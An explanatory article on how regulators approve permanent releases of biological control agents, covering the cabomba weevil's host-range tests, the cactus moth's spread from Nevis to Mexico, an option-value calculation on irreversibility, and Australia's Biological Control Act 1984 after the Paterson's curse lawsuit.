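# Approval regimes for releasing biological control agents

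## What a release permit decides and why a release is hard to undo

Classical biological control means importing a pest's natural enemy from the pest's home range into a country the pest has invaded, and letting it breed there permanently. The pest, called the target, is often a plant or insect that arrived without the insects, mites and diseases that kept its numbers down at home. The imported enemy is called the biological control agent. Once the agent maintains its own population, biologists say it has established, and nobody has to reapply it. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, agents released against a weed usually multiply on the abundant plant until it declines, then decline themselves, and both populations settle at a lower level.

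Two other practices are also called biological control. In an inundative release, a grower releases overwhelming numbers of mass-reared insects or mites to reduce a pest quickly, and expects to do it again. A biopesticide is usually a live pathogen that the user sprays much like a chemical. These definitions follow the *Code of Conduct for the Import and Release of Exotic Biological Control Agents* (1996) of the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. The effect of both mostly fades when the user stops, and only classical control is intended to persist. The difference is still one of degree, because a live pathogen may also multiply and persist, and the FAO code covers biopesticides for that reason.

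Biological control is cheap because the agents persist. Cullen, Palmer and Sheppard (2023), in *Biological control of weeds in Australia*, put the average return on Australian weed programs at 23 to 1. Persistence also makes a release hard to undo. A farmer can stop spraying, but nobody has a comparable way to withdraw an insect that lives wherever its weed grows, across a whole river system. So the official who signs a release permit is deciding whether to add a species to the country's fauna, on everyone's land at once. Many released species fail to establish. Of 288 species of weed agent released in Australia, Cullen and colleagues count 196 that established and 101 that gave partial or complete control. But researchers are still poor at predicting which ones will do well, so a regulator can't treat likely failure as a safeguard.

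Regulators of biological control agents have long had to decide, from tests in confinement, whether to release something that acts by itself and may be impossible to recall. People concerned with autonomous AI systems, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each step, therefore look at this field to learn which parts of the procedure would carry over to AI.

### The search and the test list

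Cabomba (*Cabomba caroliniana*) is a South American water plant, once sold for aquariums, that now chokes lakes and reservoirs in eastern Australia. In *Application to release the cabomba weevil Hydrotimetes natans* (2020), CSIRO scientists Kumaran, Vance and Raghu explain that rules restrict herbicides around drinking water and that mechanical removal usually costs too much. They asked for permission to release the weevil instead.

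The search for that insect had begun in 2003. According to CSIRO's *Previous research (2003-2023)*, the agency and an Argentine partner surveyed the plant's home range until 2009 and identified three candidates, two moths and a weevil. Australian officials endorsed cabomba as a target in 2005 or 2006 (CSIRO's documents give different years). Australia requires this step before anyone may apply to release an agent. Further surveys from 2017 to 2019, guided by a model that matched South American climates to the Australian infestations, found no better candidate than the weevil. The team then brought weevils from Paraguay and Argentina into quarantine. They needed several shipments to establish a colony because nobody yet knew how the insect lived.

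In quarantine, researchers try to find the agent's host range, the set of species on which it can feed or develop. They can't test every plant in a country, so they usually choose test species by the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which Cullen and colleagues trace to a 1974 paper by the weed researcher Wapshere. An insect adapted to one plant is most likely to accept that plant's closest relatives, so the list starts with the target weed's genus, then moves to the rest of its family and to related families in the same taxonomic order. Wapshere also added "safeguard" species unrelated to the target. In 2003, Briese proposed dropping much of this safeguard list because modern family trees of plants are a better guide. Before the 1970s, Australian programs tested only economically important plants, so a native species could go untested.

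Cabomba has few close relatives to test in Australia. The only other member of its family there is the native watershield (*Brasenia schreberi*). The next closest relatives are the water lilies, followed by *Trithuria*, a genus of tiny moss-like water plants, some of them threatened. All other flowering plants are distant relatives. Kumaran and colleagues list 17 test species, 14 tested in Australia and 3 in Argentina, but CSIRO's project history gives the total as 16.

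The tree of heaven has no relatives of its own family in Europe, so *Field Assessment of the Host Range of Aculus mosoniensis*, a study of a mite that attacks the tree, tested plants from the same order, along with plants of economic value or similar ecology. All 14 test species also had to be available from Italian nurseries. Rare plants are even harder to test. Researchers sometimes cannot obtain or grow the endangered species that a regulator most wants to protect, so they test a surrogate species instead. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* proposes collecting the living plant's scent and recording how the agent responds to it, and argues that this is better than testing a surrogate.

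### Three kinds of test

In a no-choice test, the researcher confines the agent with a single plant species to see whether it feeds and lays eggs there. *Successes we may not have had*, a retrospective analysis of weed agents in the United States, explains that this measures the fundamental host range, meaning every plant on which the organism can complete its life cycle. The realized host range, the set of plants it actually uses in nature, is usually smaller. To estimate it more closely, researchers run choice tests, with the target and other plants in the same cage, and open-field tests, with plants set out in an uncaged plot. Open-field tests normally have to take place abroad, where the agent already lives, because running one at home would amount to a release.

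The measured host range can shrink a good deal between no-choice tests and open-field tests. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* reports tests of a moth proposed for controlling ox-eye daisy in North America and Australia. In no-choice tests, larvae developed at least partially on 11 of 74 other plant species. When the researchers tested ten of those 11 further, the moth laid eggs on five in choice cages and on only two in the open field, both ornamentals closely related to the weed.

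The cabomba weevil's one awkward test result was on watershield. In no-choice tests, the weevil laid no eggs on any water lily or *Trithuria*, but it laid on watershield in four of six replicates, and an adult emerged in one of them. When offered cabomba and watershield together, it laid on watershield in two of five replicates; two pupae formed, and the single adult that emerged soon died. In the third and decisive trial, Kumaran and colleagues left weevils on watershield for 150 days, about three generations, and no population survived, while the colony on cabomba went through five generations in eight months. Surveys in South America had found the weevil almost only on cabomba.

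Cage tests tend to exaggerate an agent's host range because the agent doesn't have to search for its host. In the field, an insect has to find a plant by sight and smell among many others, and it can leave. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* finds that the host range is wider in the laboratory than in the field in the vast majority of cases. The same holds for agents that attack insects. *Assessing the host range of Anastatus orientalis* cites a parasitic wasp that accepted several hosts in simple laboratory trials but fewer in behavioral and field tests.

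Tests can also understate the risk, which is the more dangerous error. New Zealand researchers tested one source population of the moth *Cydia succedana*, but the released insects turned out to be a mixture of two populations with different hosts. The harm was small, and New Zealand now requires that released insects come from a tested source. A test list can also omit a plant that the insect would attack. A choice test alone can mislead because an insect may ignore a less preferred plant when the target weed is present, then turn to that plant years later, once the release has succeeded and the weed has become scarce. No-choice tests are therefore worth running even though they overstate the risk.

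### The application and the release

CSIRO applied to release the weevil in March 2020. The Australian Department of Agriculture (2021) published a draft risk analysis on 12 November 2020 and took comments for 30 days. In February 2021 it rated the overall risk "Negligible", the rating at which Australia accepts a release. Its final report recommended releasing the weevil under standard quarantine conditions. The species then needed a second approval, under national environmental law, before it could be added to the list of organisms that people may import alive.

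Weevils left quarantine for a glasshouse in July 2021, and field releases in Queensland began in March 2022. CSIRO reports six early releases at three sites, totalling 748 weevils. In May 2022 its staff found feeding damage and one pupa, which they called an early sign of persistence, but they did not claim that the weevil had established. Releases were still going on in 2026. CSIRO scientists put weevils into Lake Benalla, Victoria, on 28 May that year, according to Country News' *Weevils to combat cabomba weed*. The outcome of a release can stay uncertain for years, and nobody can recall the released population even though it may die out by itself.

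### Proof, objection and permanence

Approval regimes differ most in how they settle three matters.

The burden of proof determines who must show that a release is safe or harmful, and to what standard. In the cabomba case the applicant, CSIRO, carried the burden. It ran the tests and wrote the application, and the department judged the result. The standard matters as much as who must meet it, because no finite set of tests can show that an agent is harmless to everything. In the no-choice tests, one adult weevil developed on watershield, a native plant. A rule against any such development would have kept the species out, but the department accepted it on evidence that watershield could not sustain a population.

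The right to object covers who may oppose a release, at what stage, and with what effect. Some objectors fear the agent will harm other species. Others want to keep the target weed because they may use it as fodder or sell it, which is why CSIRO asked aquarium traders for their views on managing cabomba. An objection may be a comment that officials only have to consider, or it may be grounds for a lawsuit that stops the program.

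How a regime weighs permanence is the least visible of the three. It can treat permanence as part of the risk, or require something extra because of it, such as stronger evidence or a delay for more tests. The department's announcement on the weevil gives a single risk rating and no separate entry for permanence.

### When waiting pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows why permanence might deserve an entry of its own. Suppose that releasing an agent now brings a benefit of 100 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.05. The expected value is 95 − 50 = +45, so a regulator who looks only at the average would approve the release. Now suppose that a further test would always detect the bad case, but would delay the release and reduce the benefit to 90. The regulator would then release only good agents, and the expected value would be 0.95 × 90 = +85.5, much higher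 than for releasing now.

If a bad release could be reversed at a loss of 20 and nothing else changed, releasing now would yield 95 − 1 = +94, and the same test would no longer be worthwhile.

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Bad release is permanent (−1,000) | +45 | +85.5 |
| Bad release can be undone (−20) | +94 | +85.5 |

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, who argued that uncertainty about environmental costs will generally justify some restriction of an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice to develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods, where development is irreversible and the planner learns its true value before the second. The planner who waits can pick the better option after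 learning. The gain from this is the average of the best choices, minus the best choice on average:

E[max(0, *B*)] − max(0, E[*B*])

Here *B* is the uncertain payoff of going ahead later, and 0 stands for not going ahead. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. It is never negative, and this does not depend on any dislike of risk. In the example, a later release is worth either 90 or −1,000. Its expected value is 85.5 with the test and 85.5 − 50 = 35.5 without it. The quasi-option value is therefore 50, compared with an expected loss of 9.5 from delay. If a bad release can be undone, the quasi-option value falls to 1.

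Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. A delay without a test reduces the +45 to +35.5. That loss is a fair objection to slow permits but a weak argument against testing.

Real tests make mistakes, but in this example a test can make many and still be worth running. A test that caught only one bad agent in five would be barely better than releasing now. So would one that caught every bad agent but wrongly rejected nearly half the good ones. That tolerance for wrong rejections matters because cage tests often overstate host range. The conclusion is far more sensitive to the chance of disaster. If earlier tests have already brought that chance below about 1 percent, the additional test isn't worth running, even with a permanent loss of 1,000 at stake. Much of the disagreement over how strict the rules should be is about how likely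 disaster remains after the routine tests.

The example is also biased toward waiting in one respect, because it treats the loss from delay as modest and fixed. Weeds, like agents, breed and spread. Kumaran and colleagues judge that cabomba could infest waterways from Cape York, at Australia's northern tip, to Hobart in Tasmania, and a lake system lost to it during a delay may be no easier to recover than a released agent is to recall. With the figures above, the test is no longer worthwhile once delay removes more than about 53 of the 100 points of benefit.

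## The cactus moth Cactoblastis: a release that reached other countries

The calculation above assumes that whoever approves a release also bears the loss if it goes wrong, which was not true when the South American cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, was released in the Caribbean. A British colonial program brought the moth to Nevis in 1957 to clear cactus from pasture. It had reached Florida by 1989, and in 2006 it appeared on an island off Mexico. Prickly pear is a staple food in Mexico, which has more wild species of it than any other country.

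### The success in Australia

The moth's caterpillars feed in groups inside the flat pads of prickly pears (mostly *Opuntia* cacti) and hollow them out. A female stacks about 75 eggs into a stick on the tip of a spine, according to Habeck, Bennett and Miller's University of Florida guide, *Cactus Moth, Cactoblastis cactorum (Berg)*. The caterpillars burrow into a nearby pad and move to the next one when the food runs out.

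Australia imported the moth from Argentina in 1925, when American prickly pears had overrun much of Queensland. By Habeck and colleagues' figures, the insect returned 16 million acres (about 6.5 million hectares) of Queensland to farming, and the town of Dalby later put up a monument to it. *Understanding the Ghost of Cactoblastis Past* (2007), a reassessment of the campaign, argues that intensive rearing and distribution over a huge area were critical to the campaign's speed. The result made the moth an obvious candidate for release elsewhere, and South Africa, India and Hawaii all introduced it.

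### The same host range in a different flora

The moth feeds mainly on *Opuntia* and less well on a few closely related genera. Australia has no native cacti, so the moth could attack only introduced plants there. The southwestern United States and Mexico, however, are the world center of prickly pear diversity. *Mitigating the Threat of Cactoblastis cactorum to International Agriculture and Ecological Systems* (2002), a consultants' report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 114 species of prickly pear and close relatives in that region, out of more than 200 worldwide. Botanists disagree about what counts as a species, and a narrower count gives Mexico 56 native prickly pears, 38 of which grow nowhere else.

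A host-range test would have produced the same results for Australia and Mexico, but they would have been reassuring only for Australia. A centrifugal test list, which starts with the target weed's closest relatives, would have begun with other imported cacti in Australia and with dozens of native species in Mexico, most of them probable hosts.

Predicting which of those species would suffer most is harder. Habeck and colleagues describe an experiment with 14 North American cacti in which the plants females preferred for egg-laying were often not the ones on which caterpillars did best. *Opuntia streptacantha* was among the best hosts for caterpillar survival but among the least preferred for egg-laying, so a test of egg-laying choice alone would have made it look fairly safe.

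The moth can also cause losses in countries without native cacti. South African farmers grow prickly pear for fruit and fodder, and the IAEA's consultants report that the moth has destroyed entire plantations there after a few seasons of neglect.

Pemberton and Liu (2007) describe the program on Nevis as an attempt to control native prickly pears that had become pasture weeds. The moth later reached the Florida Keys, where one of these species, *Opuntia triacantha*, is rare and, Habeck and colleagues report, on the "threatened" list.

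### How the moth left Nevis

*The Status of Cactoblastis cactorum* (Zimmermann, Pérez Sandi y Cuen and Bello Rivera, 2005), a survey for the IAEA and Mexico's plant-health service, traces the release to Britain's Colonial Development and Welfare Organization. Dense cactus had closed off grazing on several British islands, and its spines injured goats and sheep so badly that people had to discard infected meat. The organization asked the Commonwealth Institute of Biological Control, a research body in Trinidad, to consider biological control. The moths came from South Africa. The first shipment of 100 caterpillars and 300 egg sticks reached Nevis on 4 April 1957 (García Tudurí, Martorell and Medina Gaud, 1971, *Geographical Distribution and Host Plants of the Cactus Moth*). Retired agricultural officers from the islands that used the moth told Zimmermann and colleagues that the cactus collapsed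 and normal grazing resumed.

| Place | Release or first record | How the moth arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Nevis | 1957 | Official release |
| Antigua and Montserrat | 1960 | Shipments of infested pads from Nevis |
| US Virgin Islands | By January 1963 | In dispute: a landowner or flight |
| Grand Cayman | 1970 | Shipment from Nevis |
| Cuba | 1980 | Unknown |
| Florida Keys | 1989 | Nursery trade, flight or both |

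García Tudurí and colleagues thought that the moth had flown from island to island. They pointed to Hawaii, where it was released on one island in April 1950 and had been recorded on six others by September 1957. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that it can fly so far. Researchers had observed it spreading only 2.5 to 24 km over land in Australia and South Africa. Cayman Brac, just over 100 km from infested Grand Cayman, still had plenty of cactus and no moths in 2005.

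Some of the evidence that people transported the moth is weaker than it looks. Zimmermann and colleagues cite the island of Mona as apparently free of the moth, but more than thirty years earlier García Tudurí and colleagues had listed Mona among the islands where it was abundant. Zimmermann and colleagues also state as fact that a rancher took the moth illegally to the US Virgin Islands. The 1966 paper they cite, at least in the passage that García Tudurí and colleagues quote, says only that introduction by a landowner was more probable than arrival by flight.

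The case that trade carried the moth is stronger for Florida. Habeck and Bennett (1990), in *Cactoblastis cactorum Berg*, reported the moth from the Keys in October 1989. Inspectors in Miami intercepted infested nursery cacti 17 times between 1981 and 1993, and 14 of those consignments came from one nursery in the Dominican Republic. Shipments to the United States exceeded 350,000 plants in 1986 alone. Inspectors probably missed some infested plants because the caterpillars feed inside the pads. Habeck and colleagues also cite genetic work that points to several separate introductions, probably from the Caribbean. That fits a regular plant trade, though repeated storms might produce the same pattern. If nursery plants did carry the moth, better inspection could have kept it out, and the Nevis release was only one of the causes.

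Nobody took measurements in the Caribbean after the releases, so the harm to cacti there is uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues call it severe, but they had only a short time on each island and relied partly on what people remembered. They found no evidence of extinctions, but they also found no *O. triacantha* on Montserrat after many hours of searching, and only two plants of the other main target, *O. dillenii*, on Grand Cayman. The cacti seemed to be doing better on Nevis, where Pemberton still found *O. dillenii* flowering in 2002, with clumps up to 70 meters long, although *O. triacantha* survived only as small, scattered plants that did not flower.

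### Florida to Louisiana, and the eradication in Mexico

From the Keys, the moth spread along both coasts of Florida, and the IAEA consultants estimated that it moved more than 50 km a year. It had reached Charleston, South Carolina, by 2002 and Louisiana by 2009. APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal and plant health service, proposed to eradicate it from 11 Louisiana parishes. Habeck and colleagues still give Charleston and Louisiana as the limits of its range in a text last revised in 2013.

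Mexico had far more to lose. Its farmers cultivate prickly pears on 250,000 hectares, and people harvest wild plants on more than 3 million. Habeck and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that these plants are worth over $80 million a year. The IAEA estimates that 30,000 growers produce about 300,000 tonnes a year for food, and that another 28,000 people work in processing and packing.

In 2005 Zimmermann and colleagues judged that the moth was fairly unlikely to reach Mexico from the Caribbean if the country took precautions. In August 2006, Mexico's trapping network detected it on Isla Mujeres, off Cancún. According to *Successful Area-Wide Programme that Eradicated Outbreaks of the Invasive Cactus Moth*, a second outbreak followed on Isla Contoy in May 2007. SEMARNAT, Mexico's environment ministry, also records that the moth was found in Cancún.

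Mexico's plant-health service responded with traps, restrictions, public outreach and the removal of infested plants. It couldn't spray insecticide on Isla Contoy, which is a nature reserve, so it released irradiated moths there. Radiation sterilizes female moths at a lower dose than males, so technicians choose a dose that leaves the females fully sterile and the males partly fertile. When these males mate with wild females, fewer eggs hatch, and the offspring are mostly male and highly sterile. The agriculture ministry announced success in September 2008, and the formal declaration came in 2009.

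An established population isn't always permanent, but Mexico faced small outbreaks on islands and already had traps and a sterile-moth method. The IAEA's consultants had warned in 2002 that even containing the moth would be virtually impossible once it had naturalized.

### Who took part in the decision

Zimmermann and colleagues name the British colonial organization and the institute in Trinidad as the parties to the Nevis decision. García Tudurí and colleagues add the island's agriculture department, whose staff released the moths. Neither account mentions anyone contacting the United States, Mexico or any other neighboring government. The people of Nevis also had only a limited say, since they lived in a colony.

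Other Caribbean governments made their own decisions about the moth. Dutch officials kept it out of Curaçao, despite pressure from ranchers, because they regarded the cactus as a tourist attraction. In the late 1970s, Cuban officials considered using it against an infestation of *O. dillenii* that covered more than 31,000 hectares at Guantánamo, but decided against it. The moth appeared there anyway in 1980 and controlled the cactus well, which pleased local farmers and officials. Cuba's refusal had made no difference. The first release in the region, in which Cuba had no part, had probably determined the outcome.

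### Notice, consultation or a veto

Britain could at least have notified its neighbors. A letter would have cost almost nothing, and plant inspectors could have learned what to look for in cactus shipments. But notice of a permanent release is of little use unless somebody keeps the record and passes it on, because governments forget about an insect long before it dies out. Zimmermann and colleagues briefed about 100 Caribbean officials in 2005 and found that, outside Puerto Rico, none had known the moth was present, even on islands where it had been an official project. A leading botanist in Jamaica had noticed several prickly pears declining over 20 years and couldn't explain it.

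Consultation would have required more of Britain, which would have had to hear from countries that valued the cactus before deciding. It might not have changed the decision, because the damage to pasture was visible and local, while the danger to Mexico depended on an insect crossing some 2,500 km. The one warning sign was that, by the end of 1954, the moth had appeared on four Hawaiian islands besides the one where it started. The dates of its appearance there come from a letter that García Tudurí's team received in 1970, so it isn't clear that anyone working on Nevis knew them.

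If Mexico or the United States had held a veto and understood the risk, it could have stopped the release. That would also have left Nevis with its cactus and possibly no affordable alternative; in Cuba, the general view was that herbicides would have cost too much. Vetoes also become more restrictive as more states hold them. If 20 states each had an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing to a release, all 20 would agree only about 36 percent of the time. Many weeds have valued relatives somewhere, so giving every country a veto could stop a large share of classical biological control.

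Paying for damage afterward would be a poor substitute for consent. Nevis could never have compensated Mexico for losing a crop worth $80 million a year, though Britain perhaps could have.

Any of these duties requires a list of states, and where the agent's hosts grow is a much better basis for that list than distance. The area within 24 km of Nevis, the upper end of the spread observed on land, includes St. Kitts and little else. Extending the radius to 110 km, roughly the longest sea crossing in Hawaii, adds several French and Dutch islands but is still far from reaching Florida. Nobody in 1957 could have predicted the moth's route, but botanists knew that prickly pears grew through the Caribbean and across Mexico.

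That criterion has its own problem, because trade can carry an insect to any country that grows the plant. The IAEA's consultants name Italy, Tunisia, Chile and Brazil among the countries with a cactus industry at risk. It seems reasonable to require notice to every country with native or cultivated hosts, and consultation with those connected to the release site by a chain of host plants or a regular plant trade. For the Nevis release, this would have required consulting the United States and Mexico, among others, without anyone having to forecast the spread. The FAO code and the later international standard, ISPM 3, contain clauses on neighboring countries. Gene drives raise the same question of whose consent to seek.

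### A wasp to control the moth

The main proposal for long-term control of the moth is another permanent release. APHIS's *Cactus Moth (Cactoblastis cactorum)*, a web page archived in January 2009, ruled out the moth's known natural enemies because they were not specific enough. Misidentification may have contributed to that conclusion. Pestinfo-Wiki's *Apanteles opuntiarum (parasitoid)* explains that taxonomists described this South American wasp only in 2012, after researchers had apparently confused it with *Apanteles alexanderi*, which has a broader host range. The larva of *A. opuntiarum* develops inside the living caterpillar. Smith, of Florida's agriculture department, reported in 2013 that the discovery of an apparently host-specific wasp had increased interest in biological control. Researchers were still developing the approach in the 2020s.

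A test list for the wasp would have to start with the moth's relatives. When Habeck and Bennett reported the cactus moth in Florida, they counted at least four other moths of the same subfamily on the state's prickly pears.

If the wasp follows its host, the cactus moth, it will cross the same borders. Mexico would probably welcome it, but Caribbean countries could object, because a wasp released in Florida might eventually reach places such as eastern Cuba and suppress the moth where farmers still benefit from it.

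## The Paterson's curse lawsuit and Australia's Biological Control Act 1984

Australia had a conflict over Paterson's curse, a purple-flowered pasture plant, similar to the one between Cuban and Mexican farmers over prickly pear, but within a single country. In 1980, a small group of graziers and beekeepers obtained an injunction that stopped CSIRO's program against the plant. The national parliament responded with the Biological Control Act 1984, which lets a minister authorize a release and so protect it from almost every lawsuit.

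### Why one plant has two names

Paterson's curse (*Echium plantagineum*) came to Australia from Europe in the mid-nineteenth century. The name supposedly comes from the Paterson family of New South Wales, who grew the plant in their garden in the 1880s, according to *What you should know about Paterson's curse*, a Western Australian government guide. CSIRO's *Paterson's curse, Echium plantagineum* reports thousands of seeds per square meter, which can survive for more than seven years. The plant covers more than 10 million hectares, according to the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, an Australian research organization.

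Paterson's curse is fairly nutritious, but it contains pyrrolizidine alkaloids, which are poisonous to livestock. *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Biological Control of Echium Weed Species* (Nordblom, Smyth and colleagues, 2001) explains that animals that graze it gain less weight and grow less wool, and some die. Farmers are better off without it where good pasture would otherwise grow. In dry country, however, it survives drought and feeds sheep. Its flowers are also a good source of nectar for bees. People who value it for these reasons call it Salvation Jane.

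A 1985 government inquiry estimated how many more or fewer animals farms in each district could carry if Paterson's curse disappeared. Nordblom and colleagues cite figures from the inquiry ranging from 20 percent more animals to 10 percent fewer. The two sides could therefore want opposite outcomes even if they agreed on all the facts about the plant.

### The lawsuit

CSIRO began surveying the plant's natural enemies in 1972 from its base in Montpellier, France. Its scientists chose eight possible agents from at least 100 insect species and had the first in quarantine in Canberra by 1979. In 1980 they released a moth, *Dialectica scalariella*, whose caterpillars tunnel inside the leaves.

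Earlier disputes of this kind had ended in agreement. Skeleton weed had some grazing value in a few regions, and Cullen and colleagues report that representatives of the affected regions and interests settled the matter by discussion. The people who valued Salvation Jane did not accept that process.

Four people sued CSIRO in the High Court of Australia. Whalan and Kaney (1986), in *Biotechnology and the Law*, name them as Ronald MacPerry, John William Hincks, Stephen John Victor and Paul Griffiths. They sued in private nuisance, which protects people against unlawful interference with their use or enjoyment of land. Justice Stephen granted an interim injunction, and the case then moved to the Supreme Court of South Australia, where the parties settled and discontinued the proceedings. CSIRO agreed to halt its biological control program but kept the right to ask the court to vary the injunction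 or set it aside.

An interim injunction preserves the existing situation until a trial. To grant one, a judge normally needs to find only that the plaintiffs have an arguable case and that waiting would do less damage than going ahead. Plaintiffs opposing a permanent release have an advantage at this stage, because winning at trial would achieve little once the insects had established. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether releasing the moth was a nuisance or whether beekeepers had any right to the weed's nectar.

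The case still alarmed people working in biological control. According to Cullen and colleagues, the legal discussions made it clear that a landowner who could prove unlawful interference could halt a national program, even if the interference affected only that person's land. Whalan and Kaney feared that several other useful programs would be shelved and that impatient people would release organisms themselves, as somebody had already done with a blackberry rust, a fungal disease, in Gippsland, Victoria.

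The effect on the program shows in budget figures that Nordblom and colleagues assembled. Contributions in kind, which include CSIRO's own funds and those of four states, fell from about A$259,000 in 1981 to A$48,000 in 1982, and the table shows none from 1983 to 1986.

### What a declaration does

The *Biological Control Act 1984* took effect in November 1984. The account below follows the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's compilation of the Act as in force in July 2024. Parliament has changed several important provisions since it passed the original Act.

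Using the Act is voluntary, and a release that would be lawful without it stays lawful. Applicants seek a declaration, which shields releases from lawsuits. An agency that releases an organism without one can be sued under the ordinary law of nuisance and negligence.

The Act also doesn't replace the permits that an imported insect needs. It has a clause stating that it doesn't allow anyone to breach the Biosecurity Act 2015 or the wildlife trade rules in the main national environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act). The 1984 text had the same clause but referred to the quarantine and wildlife laws of that time.

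Any person or organization may apply to the Commonwealth Biological Control Authority, which is the federal minister who sits on a council of agriculture ministers. The minister normally refers the application to this council. If the council rejects it, the minister must pass on any reasons the council gave and describe any circumstances in which a later application might succeed.

### Separate declarations for the weed and the insect

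The minister declares the target and the agent separately. An application to declare a target has to identify the organism and explain why it is causing harm and why biological control is likely to work. An application to declare an agent has to identify it and describe how it could control the target. The Act doesn't list host-specificity tests among the things an application must contain, although regulations may add requirements. Scientists carry out host-specificity tests for the biosecurity approval.

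Separating the two declarations keeps apart two disputes that are easy to confuse. The beekeepers objected because the moth might succeed in controlling Paterson's curse, not because it might attack other plants. Under the Act, that objection belongs at the target declaration, when the minister considers who would lose if the plant declined. When the minister later considers an agent, the Act excludes any harm that results from controlling the target. The minister then considers only the harm the agent might do in other ways, such as by feeding on a native plant or a crop.

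The advantage of this order is that a dispute over whether people want a weed gone can be settled before anyone spends years testing insects against it. Anyone who depends on the weed, such as a beekeeper, has to object early, because that dispute will be over by the time a particular insect is up for approval.

### Notice and submissions

Once the council has unanimously recommended a target, the minister must publish a notice in the official gazette and in at least one newspaper circulating in each state and in the Australian Capital Territory, the area around Canberra. The notice must describe the harm the organism is believed to cause and any benefits of leaving it without biological control. A notice for Paterson's curse would have had to mention its use for honey and drought fodder.

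Objectors and supporters then have six weeks to send written submissions, and the minister can extend the deadline. The minister must consider the submissions but doesn't have to follow them. The procedure for an agent is much the same, except that the minister can choose whether to advertise in newspapers.

### The test when some people will lose

The minister can declare an organism a target only if satisfied that it causes harm and that biological control is likely to work. Under the Act, an organism causes harm if controlling it "would be for the public benefit", so an applicant doesn't have to show that a weed hurts everyone, or even most people.

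The minister must then be satisfied either that controlling the organism throughout Australia would cause no significant harm to any person or to the environment, or that the harm would be "significantly less" than the harm from leaving it uncontrolled. The Act therefore favors leaving the organism alone in close cases. For example, a minister could reasonably refuse a program with gains of 35 and losses of 30, even though it would produce a surplus, because the losses are not significantly smaller than the gains.

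An agent that would itself do significant harm must also pass a comparison. Its harm must be significantly less than the harm from leaving the target uncontrolled, and significantly less than the harm from other available methods, such as herbicide or a different insect. An agent with a moderate risk could therefore be approved for a weed that nothing else controls, but not for one that farmers can safely spray.

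Neither test includes reversibility. Permanence counts only to the extent that it increases the expected harm, and the minister doesn't have to separately weigh the value of learning more before release. The Act allows conditions on who may release an agent and in what circumstances, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor it afterward.

In an emergency, the minister can skip the notice and the submissions, but the test is then stricter. The minister must be satisfied that the agent would have no significant adverse effects, whatever its benefits.

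### Inquiries and the unanimity rule

The minister may order a public inquiry if there is evidence that a program would harm a person or the environment and nobody has adequately investigated it. Either a specially appointed commission or a standing economic body may run the inquiry. For inquiries into targets, the standing body is now the Productivity Commission. A special commission takes evidence on oath, normally in public, and can summon witnesses and documents. It has to assess the benefits and disadvantages "from the broad community viewpoint", and the minister can't direct how it does so. Once the minister has ordered an inquiry, the decision on the application has to wait for the report, and this is the only point at which the Act provides for learning more before a decision.

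The original Act had a further option, an inquiry under environmental impact law. Parliament has since removed it.

In 1986 Parliament also gave every member of the council a veto, by allowing the minister to declare a target or an agent only if all the members recommend it. The current definition of the council refers to a body of the federal, state and territory agriculture ministers and their New Zealand counterpart, if such a body exists. That would give New Zealand a veto over declarations in Australia, which no neighbor had over the Nevis release. However, nothing in the Act suggests that Parliament was thinking of insects crossing the Tasman Sea.

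The council would have ten members, representing six states, two mainland territories and the two national governments. At the 95 percent chance of agreement assumed above for neighboring states, all ten would agree about 60 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher because ministers rely on much the same advice. But a state that expects little benefit from a program has little reason to approve it and upset its own beekeepers.

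The rule can also work against objectors. The minister needs a unanimous recommendation to order an inquiry too, so one member who supports a release can block the inquiry its opponents want.

### Review and revocation

Objectors can ask a tribunal to review a decision not to hold an inquiry, a target or agent declaration that contradicts an inquiry's findings, or any emergency declaration. It is unclear how much a tribunal could do about a decision not to hold an inquiry if the council itself had refused to recommend one. The Act doesn't provide for review of an ordinary declaration that agrees with the inquiry, so a beekeeper who thought both the commission and the minister had got the balance wrong would have no appeal on the merits under it. The July 2024 text names the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for these reviews, but Parliament had by then passed an amendment as part of replacing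 that tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal.

The minister can revoke a declaration if the council unanimously approves. The Act sets no test for revocation and doesn't require a review after a set time. Unless revoked, a declaration stays in force however long ago the last release took place. Revocation ends the legal protection for future releases but doesn't affect insects already breeding in the field.

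### The bar on lawsuits

While a declaration is in force, nobody can sue to prevent a release that complies with it, and almost nobody can sue for damages. If a court order against an organism is already in force when the minister declares the organism an agent, the Act also bars anyone from bringing or continuing proceedings to enforce that order against releases in the ACT. This clause fits the *Echium* injunction so closely that the drafters must have had that injunction in mind.

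A claim for damages survives only if the loss results from a significant effect of the release on other organisms and the minister failed to take that effect into account. Experts in Australia must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to expect, that the release could have this effect.

| Could experts have expected the effect? | Did the minister take it into account? | Can the injured person claim damages? |
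|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |

This gives applicants a good reason to disclose every risk they know of, because a concealed or overlooked danger can lead to a lawsuit, while one that the minister considered and accepted can't. People who suffer a harm that nobody could have foreseen bear the whole loss, even though they had no opportunity to object to it.

Beekeepers can't claim for the loss of nectar from Paterson's curse, because any minister who declares the plant a target will have considered that loss. Even where the exception applies, a court can award damages but can't stop the release.

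### Why the states needed their own laws

The national parliament has limited powers over biological control, so it wrote the Biological Control Act 1984 for the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) and a few external territories. The ACT is tiny compared with the area Paterson's curse covers. An ACT law would not have protected a CSIRO scientist who released insects on a farm in South Australia.

The Act bars damages claims over harm that a release in Canberra causes in a state, but Whalan and Kaney expected the common law to apply in full once an agent crossed into a state without similar legislation.

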